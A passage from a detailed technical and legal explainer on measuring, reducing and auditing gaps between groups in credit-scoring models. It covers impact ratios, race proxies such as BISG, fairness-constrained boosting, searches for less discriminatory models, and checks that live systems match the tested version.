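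Calibrating the model's scores can also invalidate a proof. If the lender applies a single rising curve to every score, a monotonicity proof still holds. A proof that changing age moves the log-odds by at most 0.05 may not, because calibration that doubles the log-odds also doubles the difference. If the lender fits a separate curve for each segment, the validator has to include those curves in the solver's copy of the model and run the proof again. The validator also has to rerun the proof whenever the lender retrains the model, because the old proof covers trees that are no longer in use.

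## Measuring and reducing gaps between groups

Approval rates depend on who applies, so a tester has to estimate the gaps between groups from data. The tester must choose a measure, allow for chance and often guess each applicant's group. A developer can shrink a large gap in several ways, each of which carries some legal risk.

### Approval rates and error rates

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 900 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B 700 would. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default. It therefore approves 810 + 30 = 840 people in group A and 630 + 90 = 720 in group B.

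| Measure | In this example | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 72% / 84% = 0.86 | Is the gap large enough that someone has to justify the model? |
| Difference in approval rates | 84% − 72% = 12 points | The same question, and whether the gap could be due to chance |
| Difference in error rates | 10% − 10% = 0 points, among people who would repay | Does the justification hold equally well for both groups? |

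The first two measures can give very different impressions. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the impact ratio is 0.97, which looks harmless, but the second group's refusal rate is 2.5 times the first's. A lender that approves nearly everyone should compare refusal rates as well.

Error rates matter more once the lender has to defend the gap. In the example, it can reply that it turns away one in ten creditworthy applicants in each group. If it turned away one in five creditworthy applicants in group B, the difference in repayment would no longer explain the whole gap. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) criticises the traditional analysis of alternatives for looking only at whether groups receive equal decisions. Error rates are hard to measure in lending, though, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

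A model usually can't equalise both approval rates and error rates between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 90% of group A and 70% of group B would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve applicants at those same rates. To approve 80% of each group instead, the lender would have to refuse 100 people in group A who would repay and lend to 100 in group B who would default.

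None of these measures shows by itself that a model discriminates. For this reason, the French financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), separates disparity, bias and discrimination, and treats discrimination as a judgement that depends on norms and context. US regulators have not told lenders which measure to use. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by the policy group Upturn and academic co-authors, draws on 35 interviews across the lending industry. One participant complained that there were "still no metrics", and the participants' firms tested for gaps in widely varying ways.

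### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule dates from August 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the labour and justice departments jointly published *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). It is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people.

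Sample size matters a great deal. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men. The rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails the four-fifths rule. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a tester divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two groups that really have the same selection rate:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

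Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 160/450 or about 0.36. The standard error is about 0.045, so z is 0.10/0.045, or about 2.2. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Courts often treat a z of about 2 or more as significant.

A smaller employer that selects 6 of 20 women and 10 of 25 men would have the same rates and ratio, but z would be only about 0.7, and chance would produce such a gap about half the time. If women and men at this employer each had a 36% chance of selection, the women's rate would still fall below four-fifths of the men's about 30% of the time.

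In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a lender approves 80% of 100,000 applicants in one group and 79% of 100,000 in another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99, but the z-statistic for the difference is about 5.5. The gap is almost certainly real, but it may be too small to act on.

A tester should therefore report the ratio with a confidence interval, not just a pass or fail. For the larger employer, the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.97. The data are good evidence that women's chances are lower, but they do not establish that the true ratio is below 0.8. For the smaller employer, the interval runs from about 0.33 to 1.71, which is too wide to show whether women's chances are lower or higher than men's.

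The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. In October 2026, the EEOC sent a proposal to rescind its disparate impact guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Workers could still sue under the statute.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Every measure so far requires the tester to know who belongs to which group. US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and ethnicity, but lenders generally may not collect them for other kinds of credit. They rely instead on a race proxy, an estimate made from each applicant's name and address. Colorado's draft test for insurers also uses one.

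The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, according to the census, and then adjusts for where the applicant lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, where r is the racial group, s the surname and g the area:

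P(r given s, g) = P(r given s) × P(g given r) / the sum of the same product over all groups.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with the applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black. One in every 100,000 White Americans lives in the applicant's neighbourhood, as do six in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black, so the applicant has a 2.4/3.0 = 80% chance of being Black. A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by how common the applicant's first name is in each group. If the name is twice as common among White people as among Black people, the products become 1.2 and 2.4, and the chance falls to 67%.

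Estimates for real people look similar. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives someone called Diaz in the Californian ZIP code 90403 an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being White.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and a neighbourhood. The underlying data are also incomplete, because the census often undercounts minority groups and its surname files omit many rarer minority surnames, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out.

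#### How the errors bias a measured gap

Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records both names and self-reported race. They labelled each voter with the most probable race. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black, which Xin and colleagues describe as relatively high accuracy. But the same table shows that the program labelled only 65% of Black voters correctly and labelled 32% of them White.

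They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, and compared groups. The figures are in dollars a month, relative to White voters.

| Source of the race labels | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 2.66 | 3.55 | 2.04 |
| Proxy, if only the mixing of groups mattered | 1.71 | 2.52 | 1.68 |
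| Proxy, with the actual premiums | 3.42 | 3.32 | 1.77 |

The second row shows the effect of wrong labels when the errors are otherwise unrelated to premiums. About 22% of the people labelled Black are White, which pulls the average for people labelled Black down to $2.08 above the true White average. About 11% of the people labelled White are Black, which helps to push the average for people labelled White up to $0.37 above the true White average. The measured gap is therefore $1.71, about a third less than the real one.

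With the actual premiums, however, the proxy overstates the gap between Black and White voters by 29%. The program relies on addresses, so its errors are correlated with premiums. A White voter in a mostly Black neighbourhood is more likely to be labelled Black and also pays that neighbourhood's higher premium. After controlling for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with the proxy ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74). Premiums in these data vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so location matters more than it would in most credit models, and a lender should expect a different error, possibly in the other direction.

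Studies of lending also disagree about the direction of the error. Two mortgage studies reviewed by Xin and colleagues found that proxies exaggerated racial gaps, while Greenwald and co-authors found that proxies understated them in loan approvals. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on an alternative proxy, reports that proxy errors biased the approval gap in Greenwald's small-business lending data by up to 43%. It also notes that BISG often misclassifies minority people in affluent neighbourhoods as White. If they are the minority applicants most likely to get a loan, the people BISG still labels as minorities will have a lower approval rate than the group as a whole.

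Marriage adds an error that affects mainly women. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) derives the resulting bias as the product of three quantities: how many women in a group have a married surname typical of another race, how much less likely the proxy is to place them in their own group, and how much their outcomes differ from those of the group's other women. Suppose that 20% of a group's women have such surnames, that the proxy's chance of labelling them correctly is 60 percentage points lower, and that lenders approve them 5 points more often. The bias is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.6 points, which is small, but it grows quickly in groups where women often marry men of another race. Researchers can estimate the first quantity from census data on intermarriage without knowing anyone's maiden name.

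A tester can avoid some of these errors by using the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person one label, since results based on labels can change a lot with the chosen threshold. But weighting does not remove the bias. Kallus, Mao and Zhou, whose work Xin and colleagues summarise, showed that proxies generally determine only a range of possible gaps, so a proxy-based impact ratio of 0.82 is weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8. The firm can check its proxy on customers whose race it lawfully knows, such as mortgage borrowers, though they may not resemble its other applicants.

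### Reweighting past borrowers

The simplest way to reduce a gap is to change how much each past borrower counts in training. Reweighting (researchers usually call it "reweighing") gives each person the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome),

which makes group and repayment unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose a lender has 800 past borrowers from group A, of whom 720 repaid, and 200 from group B, of whom 140 repaid.

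| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 people, weight 0.96 | 80 people, weight 1.40 |
| Group B | 140 people, weight 1.23 | 60 people, weight 0.47 |

With these weights, both groups have a repayment rate of 86%, the rate for all borrowers together. In gradient boosting, the program multiplies each borrower's prediction error and uncertainty by the weight before it computes a leaf's value. The earlier example leaf, with eight borrowers who repaid and two who defaulted, had a value of 0.86 without weights. If all ten belong to group B, the value rises to 1.21, and if all ten belong to group A, it falls to 0.67. Most leaves contain both groups, and the weights change a leaf's value most where one group predominates.

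Monotonicity constraints still work on reweighted data because the program bounds the leaf values whatever the weights. The lender must recalibrate the model, however, because its predicted probabilities now describe a population in which both groups repay equally often. Recalibrating with a single rising curve for everyone keeps the new ranking, while using a separate curve for each group would bring back much of the gap and use the protected trait in live decisions.

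Reweighting does not target a particular ratio, so the developer has to measure the ratio that results. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested it on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of loans defaulted within a year. The disadvantaged group was an ethnic and socioeconomic minority, and no model used sensitive traits as inputs.

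| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighting | 1.1 points lower | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

If the logistic model is the right baseline, reweighting raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Alcarva's abstract does not identify the model that was reweighted, and the neural network started from a lower ratio. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the score, and penalises the first model whenever those predictions are correct. The debiased model was still more accurate than the ordinary logistic regression and had a much smaller gap. These results come from a single lender, and Alcarva's more accurate models had wider gaps before they were corrected.

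### Boosting under a fairness constraint

A developer who wants to aim at a specific limit can build it into training. FairGBM, a modified version of LightGBM, does this for boosted trees. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, developed it at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. Let L(f) be the ordinary prediction error of a model f, and let R_a(f) be the share of creditworthy people in group a whom it refuses. The problem is to

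minimise L(f) subject to R_a(f) − R_b(f) ≤ ε for every pair of groups a and b.

The developer can replace R with another error rate or with the approval rate. A standard technique turns the limit into a penalty. Each constraint gets a multiplier λ that sets how heavily training penalises a violation, and the program adjusts the multipliers as it runs.

Boosting needs to know how a small change in a person's score would change the penalty. A refusal rate doesn't provide that information, because it changes only when someone crosses the cutoff. For people who repaid, FairGBM therefore replaces "refused or not" with the smooth quantity log(1 + e^(−score)), which falls steadily as the score rises. Each round has two steps:

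1. The program fits a new tree to the ordinary errors plus the penalty, using the smooth quantity.
2. It measures the true refusal rates. If a gap exceeds ε, it raises the corresponding multiplier, and if not, it lowers it, though never below zero.

If two borrowers repaid and both currently score 0, a predicted repayment chance of one half, ordinary training pushes both scores up with a strength of 0.5. With a multiplier of 0.4, and ignoring an adjustment for group size, the push becomes 0.7 for the borrower whose group has the higher refusal rate and 0.3 for the other. So the method can close a gap partly by refusing more good borrowers in the group with the lower refusal rate. A developer should check how each group's refusal rate changed, as well as the difference between the rates.

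Cruz and colleagues compared FairGBM with ordinary LightGBM, training 100 models of each kind and choosing by a score that gave accuracy three times the weight of fairness. On a fairness scale where 100% means equal error rates, the results on unseen test data were:

| Task | Groups | Fairness, LightGBM → FairGBM | Performance, LightGBM → FairGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income over $50,000 from 1.6 million census records | Men and women | 74.6% → 99.3% | 81.1% → 81.7% of people classified correctly |
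| Detecting fraudulent bank account applications | Age groups | 66.6% → 87.5% | 61.1% → 65.9% of fraud caught |

A constraint cannot improve the best accuracy training could reach, so the apparent performance gains probably come from model selection. Training took a little over twice as long. A rival method that also handles boosted trees took about 22 times as long on the census data and was slightly less fair. On the fraud data, another rival almost equalised the error rates but caught only 24% of the fraud.

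FairGBM's theoretical guarantee applies only to a randomised version, which uses a randomly chosen number of its trees for each applicant. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, reject random models for lending because someone who was refused could get approved by applying again. Cruz and colleagues say that the fixed model, which uses all the trees, often does about as well. The guarantee doesn't cover the fixed model, so the developer must measure the gap between groups on the finished model.

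### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Reweighting and constrained boosting change how a model is trained. A developer can also keep the training method unchanged, train many models and choose among them. This works because many models can be about equally accurate and still disagree about individual applicants. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that firms should therefore have a duty to search among these for the model with the smallest gap.

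Gillis and colleagues state the search as an optimisation problem. Let f₀ be the lender's current model, FNR the share of people who would repay whom a model refuses, and FPR the share of people who would default whom it approves. The task is to

minimise the largest difference in FNR between any two groups, subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀).

A limit on overall accuracy would be too weak. If a $1,000 loan earns $200 when the borrower repays and loses $1,000 when the borrower defaults, a model that approves 100 more good borrowers and 100 more bad ones makes the same number of mistakes as before but costs the lender $80,000.

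The program searches all linear models and either returns a better one or proves that no linear model satisfies the conditions on that dataset. It found less discriminatory models for several consumer finance tasks. A plaintiff could use such a linear model against a lender that scores with trees, provided it meets the lender's needs as well as the trees do. If the program finds nothing, a different tree ensemble might still have a smaller gap.

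#### A search with four million models

For tree ensembles, the usual method is to train repeatedly with different random choices. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much this achieves on three public datasets: incomes from an old census extract, employment in Alabama and mortgages in New York. From each dataset, they drew 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models with each of logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting, then repeated everything on 45 fresh draws. Including a second set trained under a fairness constraint, they trained about four million models. The computing time cost roughly $165.

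Across models trained in the same way, the difference in selection rates between White people and everyone else often varied by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In most cases, the model with the smallest gap was therefore nearly as accurate as the best one. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the expected gap by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough to get most of the reduction.

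Hays and colleagues also give developers a rule for when to stop. After t models, with probability 1 − α, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

The developer multiplies this by the smallest gap found so far, which is the most that any new model could remove, and stops when the product is no longer worth the cost of another model. Suppose the smallest gap is 10 points and α is 0.05. After 100 models, the next one can be expected to reduce the gap by at most 0.74 points, and after 1,000 by at most 0.1 points. The bound is cautious and in the experiments typically led to tens of unnecessary models, sometimes more, though at these prices the extra models hardly matter.

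A lender can show the calculation to a court as evidence that it searched long enough, but the calculation covers only repeated runs of the same training procedure. The lender could retrain its model a million times with the same inputs and not discover that dropping one of them, such as the college default rate that Earnest used, would halve the gap. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends also comparing different types of model, and uses mortgage lending as its case study.

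Lenders differ widely in when and how they search for fairer models. Many participants in *The Fair Lending Model* said they search only after a model fails the firm's own test for disparate impact. A few described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the best.

### What counts as equal performance

Nobody has settled how much performance a lender must give up for a less discriminatory model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) collects the standards that US agencies have used. The housing department refused to require that alternatives be "equally effective". The Federal Housing Finance Agency considered a comparable alternative sufficient, even at some minimal cost. Credit regulators have at different times asked for alternatives that were "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective",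 or that served the same purpose. In its cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB named alternatives that would have cost the companies interest revenue.

Lenders object that a small statistical loss can be expensive. If a lender makes 100,000 loans a year of $10,000 each, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the default rate means 100 more defaults and a loss of up to $1 million. They also complain that the search has no natural end. Hays and colleagues quote an industry blog's claim that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed".

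Supporters of a duty to search reply that they ask only for reasonable effort. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that a firm can hardly call a model "necessary" if it could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap. Performance estimates are also uncertain, so a lender that rejects an alternative model over a difference within the margin of error has no real evidence that the alternative is worse. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that no purely quantitative definition can work and that the law has to rely on what is reasonable.

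The objection about endless searching is now weak, because retraining takes little compute and the gains soon run out. The objection about cost is stronger. It is probably best to set the tolerated loss before the search, in money as well as AUC, because a lender that sets it afterwards can always set it just low enough to rule out a model it doesn't want. The lender Upstart and its outside monitor disagreed over this question.

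### Whether the gains hold on new data

When a developer searches many models for the one with the smallest gap, the chosen model's measured gap may be small partly by luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will then be about 5 points on average. Testing all the models on the same applicants makes the measurement errors similar, which reduces this understatement but doesn't eliminate it.

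*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues, argues that in a lawsuit, someone can almost always identify a model that would have been less discriminatory for a fixed set of past applicants, but it is much harder to know how that model would have treated people outside the set.

The remedy is to keep some data out of the search and use it once, to measure the chosen model. Hays and colleagues partly answered the doubt by computing each model's gap on the full dataset instead of only the small test sample, and the gaps still varied widely. But they warn that real lenders have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and that models trained on that much data would probably differ less from one another, so searching would achieve less than it did with 3,000 records.

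Gains from constrained training seem to hold up better on unseen data. In Cruz and colleagues' results, FairGBM's fairness score for income fell only from 99.5% on the data used to choose the model to 99.3% on the test data. For fraud, it fell from 89.3% to 87.5%. However, Cruz and colleagues randomly split census data from a single year, so the income test doesn't show how the model would perform if the mix of applicants changed, and a lender has to keep measuring the gap after launch.

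### Whether the remedy is itself disparate treatment

All these methods use the protected trait, or a proxy for it, at some stage, so opponents can accuse the firm of acting because of race. The accusation is easy to make against FairGBM, because two past borrowers with identical records influence the trees by different amounts if they belong to different groups. Like the CFPB, the EEOC has moved towards the opponents' view. In June 2026 it withdrew decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action, which it considered out of step with employment law (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*).

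Defenders reply that the finished model does not use race. If a tester changes only the race in an applicant's record, the score stays the same, so applicants who differ only in race are treated alike. Defenders can also point to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven had engaged in disparate treatment when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing a model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results.

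The defenders' reply is convincing for a search among models trained without racial data, because the developer uses race only to compare the candidates. It is less convincing for constrained boosting, because a program that must narrow a racial gap without using race as an input can learn to favour inputs that stand in for race, such as living in certain neighbourhoods. An opponent could call these inputs intentional proxies, which Regulation B now bans even when the lender means them to help a group.

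A cautious US lender would therefore first look for inputs that widen the gap without improving predictions, then search among models trained without the protected trait. It would also record a business reason for the model it chose, as evidence of its intentions.

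## Checking that the live system is the one that was tested

A proof or a measured gap describes one version of a model. Before anyone applies that result to live decisions, they have to confirm that the live system runs that version, gives it the same inputs and acts on its output in the same way.

### Fingerprinting the tested version

The validator first saves a fixed copy of everything that affects a decision: the model file, the code that prepares the inputs, the calibration curve, the knockout rules, the cutoffs and the software version numbers. A hash function then turns each file into a short string, called its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint has 64 characters, and changing one leaf value in one tree produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the firm gives the auditor the fingerprints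 on the day of the test, it cannot later present a different file as the tested one.

Comparing the fingerprints of the live files with the recorded ones catches replaced models and edited settings. A mismatch can be harmless, because saving the same trees in another format also changes the fingerprint. A match shows that the right file is on the server, but not that the server is using it. Cutoffs are also easy to leave out of the check, since many firms keep them in a separate database that staff can edit without touching the model.

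### Replaying live decisions

The validator checks what the server used by running the logged inputs of past applicants through the fixed copy and comparing the results with the live ones. Tree ensembles score quickly (Kumar's grid test covered 1.6 billion cases in about three minutes), so a lender can replay every decision it made in a year. An auditor who gets only a random sample of 3,000 decisions and finds no mismatch can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 decisions differ.

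The pattern of mismatches usually points to the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Scores match but decisions differ | A changed cutoff, a knockout rule or an override |
| Every score is off by the same amount | A different starting value or calibration |
| Only applicants with blank fields differ | Changed handling of missing values |
| Scores differ irregularly | Another version of the model |
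| Scores differ only in the last digits | Rounding |

Rounding differences are normal because, as *ZKBoost* notes, ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware or with different compilers. The validator should allow a small tolerance for scores but look at every decision that changes.

A replay has to start from the raw data. If it starts from inputs that the live system has already processed, any error in that processing affects both sides of the comparison and goes undetected.

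### A valid proof and a broken rule

Suppose a lender requires that a higher income never turn an approval into a refusal. A solver has proved that the model's score never falls as income rises, and applicants with no income on record get the lowest score. The cutoff is 610. The table shows 10,000 monthly applicants who differ only in income, and what happens after either of two later changes.

| Income on record | Applicants | Score | As tested | After a cutoff change | After a misread code |
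|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 590 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve (score 660) |
| Under 20,000 | 2,000 | 590 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 20,000 to under 40,000 | 4,600 | 620 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 40,000 or more | 3,000 | 660 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

In the first case, the lender moves everyone who earns 40,000 or more to a premium product with a cutoff of 670. It now refuses someone who earns 45,000 and approves someone who earns 25,000. The model's fingerprint still matches, and the solver would return the same proof. The replay exposes the problem immediately, because 3,000 decisions differ although all the scores match, and everyone affected earns at least 40,000.

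In the second case, the payroll firm that supplies the incomes changes its code for "no income on record" from −1 to 9999999. The lender's software turns −1 into a blank but reads the new code as an income of almost ten million. The lender now approves someone whose income of 10,000 is not on record and refuses someone with a recorded income of 15,000. The proof still holds, because the model scores a recorded income of ten million at least as high as one of 15,000.

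The second fault is much harder to find. Every fingerprint matches, because no file at the lender has changed. The replay finds no mismatch either, because the tested input code misreads the new value in the same way. The approval rate rises from 76% to 80%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. The fault is obvious only in the input data, where the share of blank incomes drops from 4% to zero and 4% of applicants now have a recorded income of exactly 9,999,999. A lender therefore needs to count blanks and extreme values for every input, preferably daily. It can also make the input code reject any value outside the range the proof covers.

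### Overrides and early refusals

Staff can override the decisions of a system that works exactly as tested. The validator therefore lists every application whose final outcome differs from the system's decision and checks that each has a recorded reason from someone with the authority to make the change. At Earnest, where underwriters had no set way of recording their reasons, this list would have contained many unexplained differences.

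Overrides can also create a gap in approval rates between groups, even if each override looks reasonable. Suppose staff review 1,000 refused applicants from each of two groups, all with scores just below the cutoff, and approve 120 from one group and 50 from the other. The z-statistic for the difference is about 5.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The validator has to read the files to see whether the recorded reasons plausibly explain the difference.

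If a knockout rule declines applicants before scoring, they may not appear in the model's log. To find them, the validator compares the number of people who started an application with the number the model scored. Outside records, such as a credit bureau's bill for the reports it supplied, help show whether the log is complete.

### Rechecking after retraining

After each retraining, the validator has to fingerprint the new file and rerun every proof. Agreement between the old and new models on a test sample does not show that they are the same model. Ceross and Zhu (2026) point out in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that evidence that they are the same has to come from the model records.

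It is hard to tell whether retraining has widened or narrowed a gap between groups, because the natural method can be biased. That method is to run both models on the same new applicants and compare the sizes of the two gaps. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the old model approves 50% of the creditworthy applicants in both groups, and the new one approves 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The gap has grown by 5 points, but with samples of 500 and 2,000 people, the measured increase averages only about 3. The old model's true gap is zero, but chance differences in either direction count as a positive gap, so its measured gap averages about 2 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more stable but no closer to 5. A lender can avoid this bias by always subtracting the groups' rates in the same order and keeping the sign, so that chance differences cancel out.

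The choice of confidence interval matters too. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of retrained models, each with 1,250 observations in each of ten periods, and counted changes of less than half a point as no real change. They calculated the intervals in two ways from the same data:

| Type of interval | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
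| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

Audits using the basic intervals reached a conclusion much more often, but about 10% of those conclusions were wrong, compared with 4% for the percentile intervals. In 13 of the 43 wrong conclusions, the audit reported that the gap had narrowed when it had not. Most audits of this size reached no conclusion with either method, so a lender that reports a narrower gap after every retraining should have to show how it calculated the uncertainty. It should also report each group's approval rate, not just the gap.

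Outside audits can take months, and a firm may want to retrain its model before one ends. An earlier method requires the retrained model to give the same answers to the auditor's queries as the original. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that the method uses so many queries that keeping every answer leaves almost no room to change the model. They propose that the firm tell the auditor which kinds of model it might switch to, so that the auditor can identify those with the same gap in approval rates. This works only if the population of applicants stays the same.

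### Changes in who applies

A gap can also widen when nobody has changed the system. Suppose a model approves 90% of applicants with a long credit history and 50% of those with a short one. In group A, 20% of applicants have a short history, compared with 30% in group B. An advertising campaign aimed at students then raises group B's share to 60%. Group B's approval rate falls from 78% to 66% while group A's stays at 82%. The impact ratio therefore drops from 0.95 to 0.80, even though a replay finds no mismatch and every proof still holds.

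Lenders often watch for such changes with the population stability index. They divide applicants into ranges, by score or by an input, and add up

(q − p) × ln(q / p)

over the ranges, where p is a range's share of applicants at the time of the test and q is its share now. By convention, a value above 0.1 calls for a closer look. If group B makes up a fifth of applicants, the campaign raises the overall share with a short history from 22% to 28%, and the index is only 0.02. For group B alone it is 0.38. A lender that calculates the index only for all applicants together would miss the change.

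A proof can also fail to cover new kinds of applicants. If the validator excluded combinations of inputs that no past applicant had, the live system should flag any new applicant who has one.

### What each kind of access can establish

An outside auditor rarely gets everything these checks require.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Gaps among the people the auditor chose to test, and any violation a query happens to hit | Whether untested inputs break a rule, and whether real applicants get the same answers |
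| Documents | What the firm intended and who approved each change | Whether the system worked as described |
| Model internals | Whether a property holds for every input | Whether this model made the live decisions |
| Live logs | How the system treated actual applicants | Whether the log is complete, and how the system would treat different people |

Internals and logs are most useful together, because replaying logged decisions through the model connects a proof about the model to real decisions. Queries are the weakest evidence for finding a cause, and *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) warns that a firm can dismiss bias found this way as "overlooked bugs". Documents cannot establish what a system does, but they may be the only evidence of why a firm chose an input, and that reason is decisive under the 2026 version of Regulation B.

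### How many queries a fairness estimate needs

An auditor who can only submit queries can estimate the gap in approval rates between groups by sending random applicants from each. The number of queries needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept, and does not depend on the model's complexity. If approval rates are near one half, a 95% margin of 5 percentage points takes about 770 queries per group, and a margin of 1 point takes about 19,200.

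The main alternative is to reconstruct the model from its outputs and measure the gap on the copy. Reconstruction usually takes more queries for more complex models, and it leaves the auditor with a copy of the firm's model.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a third method, ALeBi. Each query contains one applicant from every group, and the firm returns only the differences between their decisions. With two groups, the answer is 1, 0 or −1. The program learns to predict these differences and queries only cases it cannot yet predict. For a given type of model, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is now the share of comparisons the program gets wrong. Reducing the error from 5% to 1% therefore multiplies the maximum by about 5, compared with 25 for random sampling.

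Ajarra and Basu tested ALeBi on three small public datasets with linear models, random forests and neural networks. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally much smaller than that of random sampling or reconstruction, although reconstruction was essentially exact when it identified the right model from a limited list of candidates. The comparison somewhat favours ALeBi, because each of its queries involves several applicants. ALeBi's advantage may also be smaller for a lender's ensemble of hundreds of trees, because the maximum rises with the model's complexity.

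Any firm can make its system behave differently during an audit. Ajarra and Basu designed a version of ALeBi that tolerates some false answers, but its guarantee holds only if each answer is less than 50% likely to be false. A better defence is to make the firm commit to a model in advance, and then to check decisions that real applicants have already received.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A firm that wants to keep its model secret can still commit to it. A commitment is a fingerprint with a secret random number mixed in, so that nobody can test guesses about the model. The firm can then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving to an outsider that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing the model.

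#### One applicant's decision

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets a lender give each applicant a personal fairness certificate. The certificate is a distance, and anyone whose other inputs lie within that distance of the applicant's would get the same decision, whatever their protected traits. The lender also proves that the applicant's decision came from the committed model. On a German credit dataset, each certificate took 1.17 minutes to produce on average and was 43.5 kilobytes, and an applicant could check it in seconds. FairProof works only on neural networks, not on trees, and the largest network tested had ten neurons in its hidden layers.

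*ExpProof* (2025) applies the same idea to explanations. Its proofs show that the firm calculated an explanation correctly from the hidden model, but not that the explanation gives the principal reasons for a refusal, as US law requires. The paper reports that the proofs took roughly two to eight minutes to produce and less than half a second to check.

#### A sample of live decisions

OATH avoids producing a proof for every applicant. It has three stages:

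1. The firm commits to its model and proves that the gap between groups on a test dataset is below a limit. This took less than three minutes for datasets of up to about 45,000 people.
2. Each live applicant gets a signed decision and sends the auditor a fingerprint of their inputs and the outcome. This takes about a quarter of a second.
3. Later, the firm proves that the gap across all the logged decisions is below the limit. The auditor then picks a random sample from each group, and the firm proves that each sampled decision came from the committed model and matches the applicant's fingerprint.

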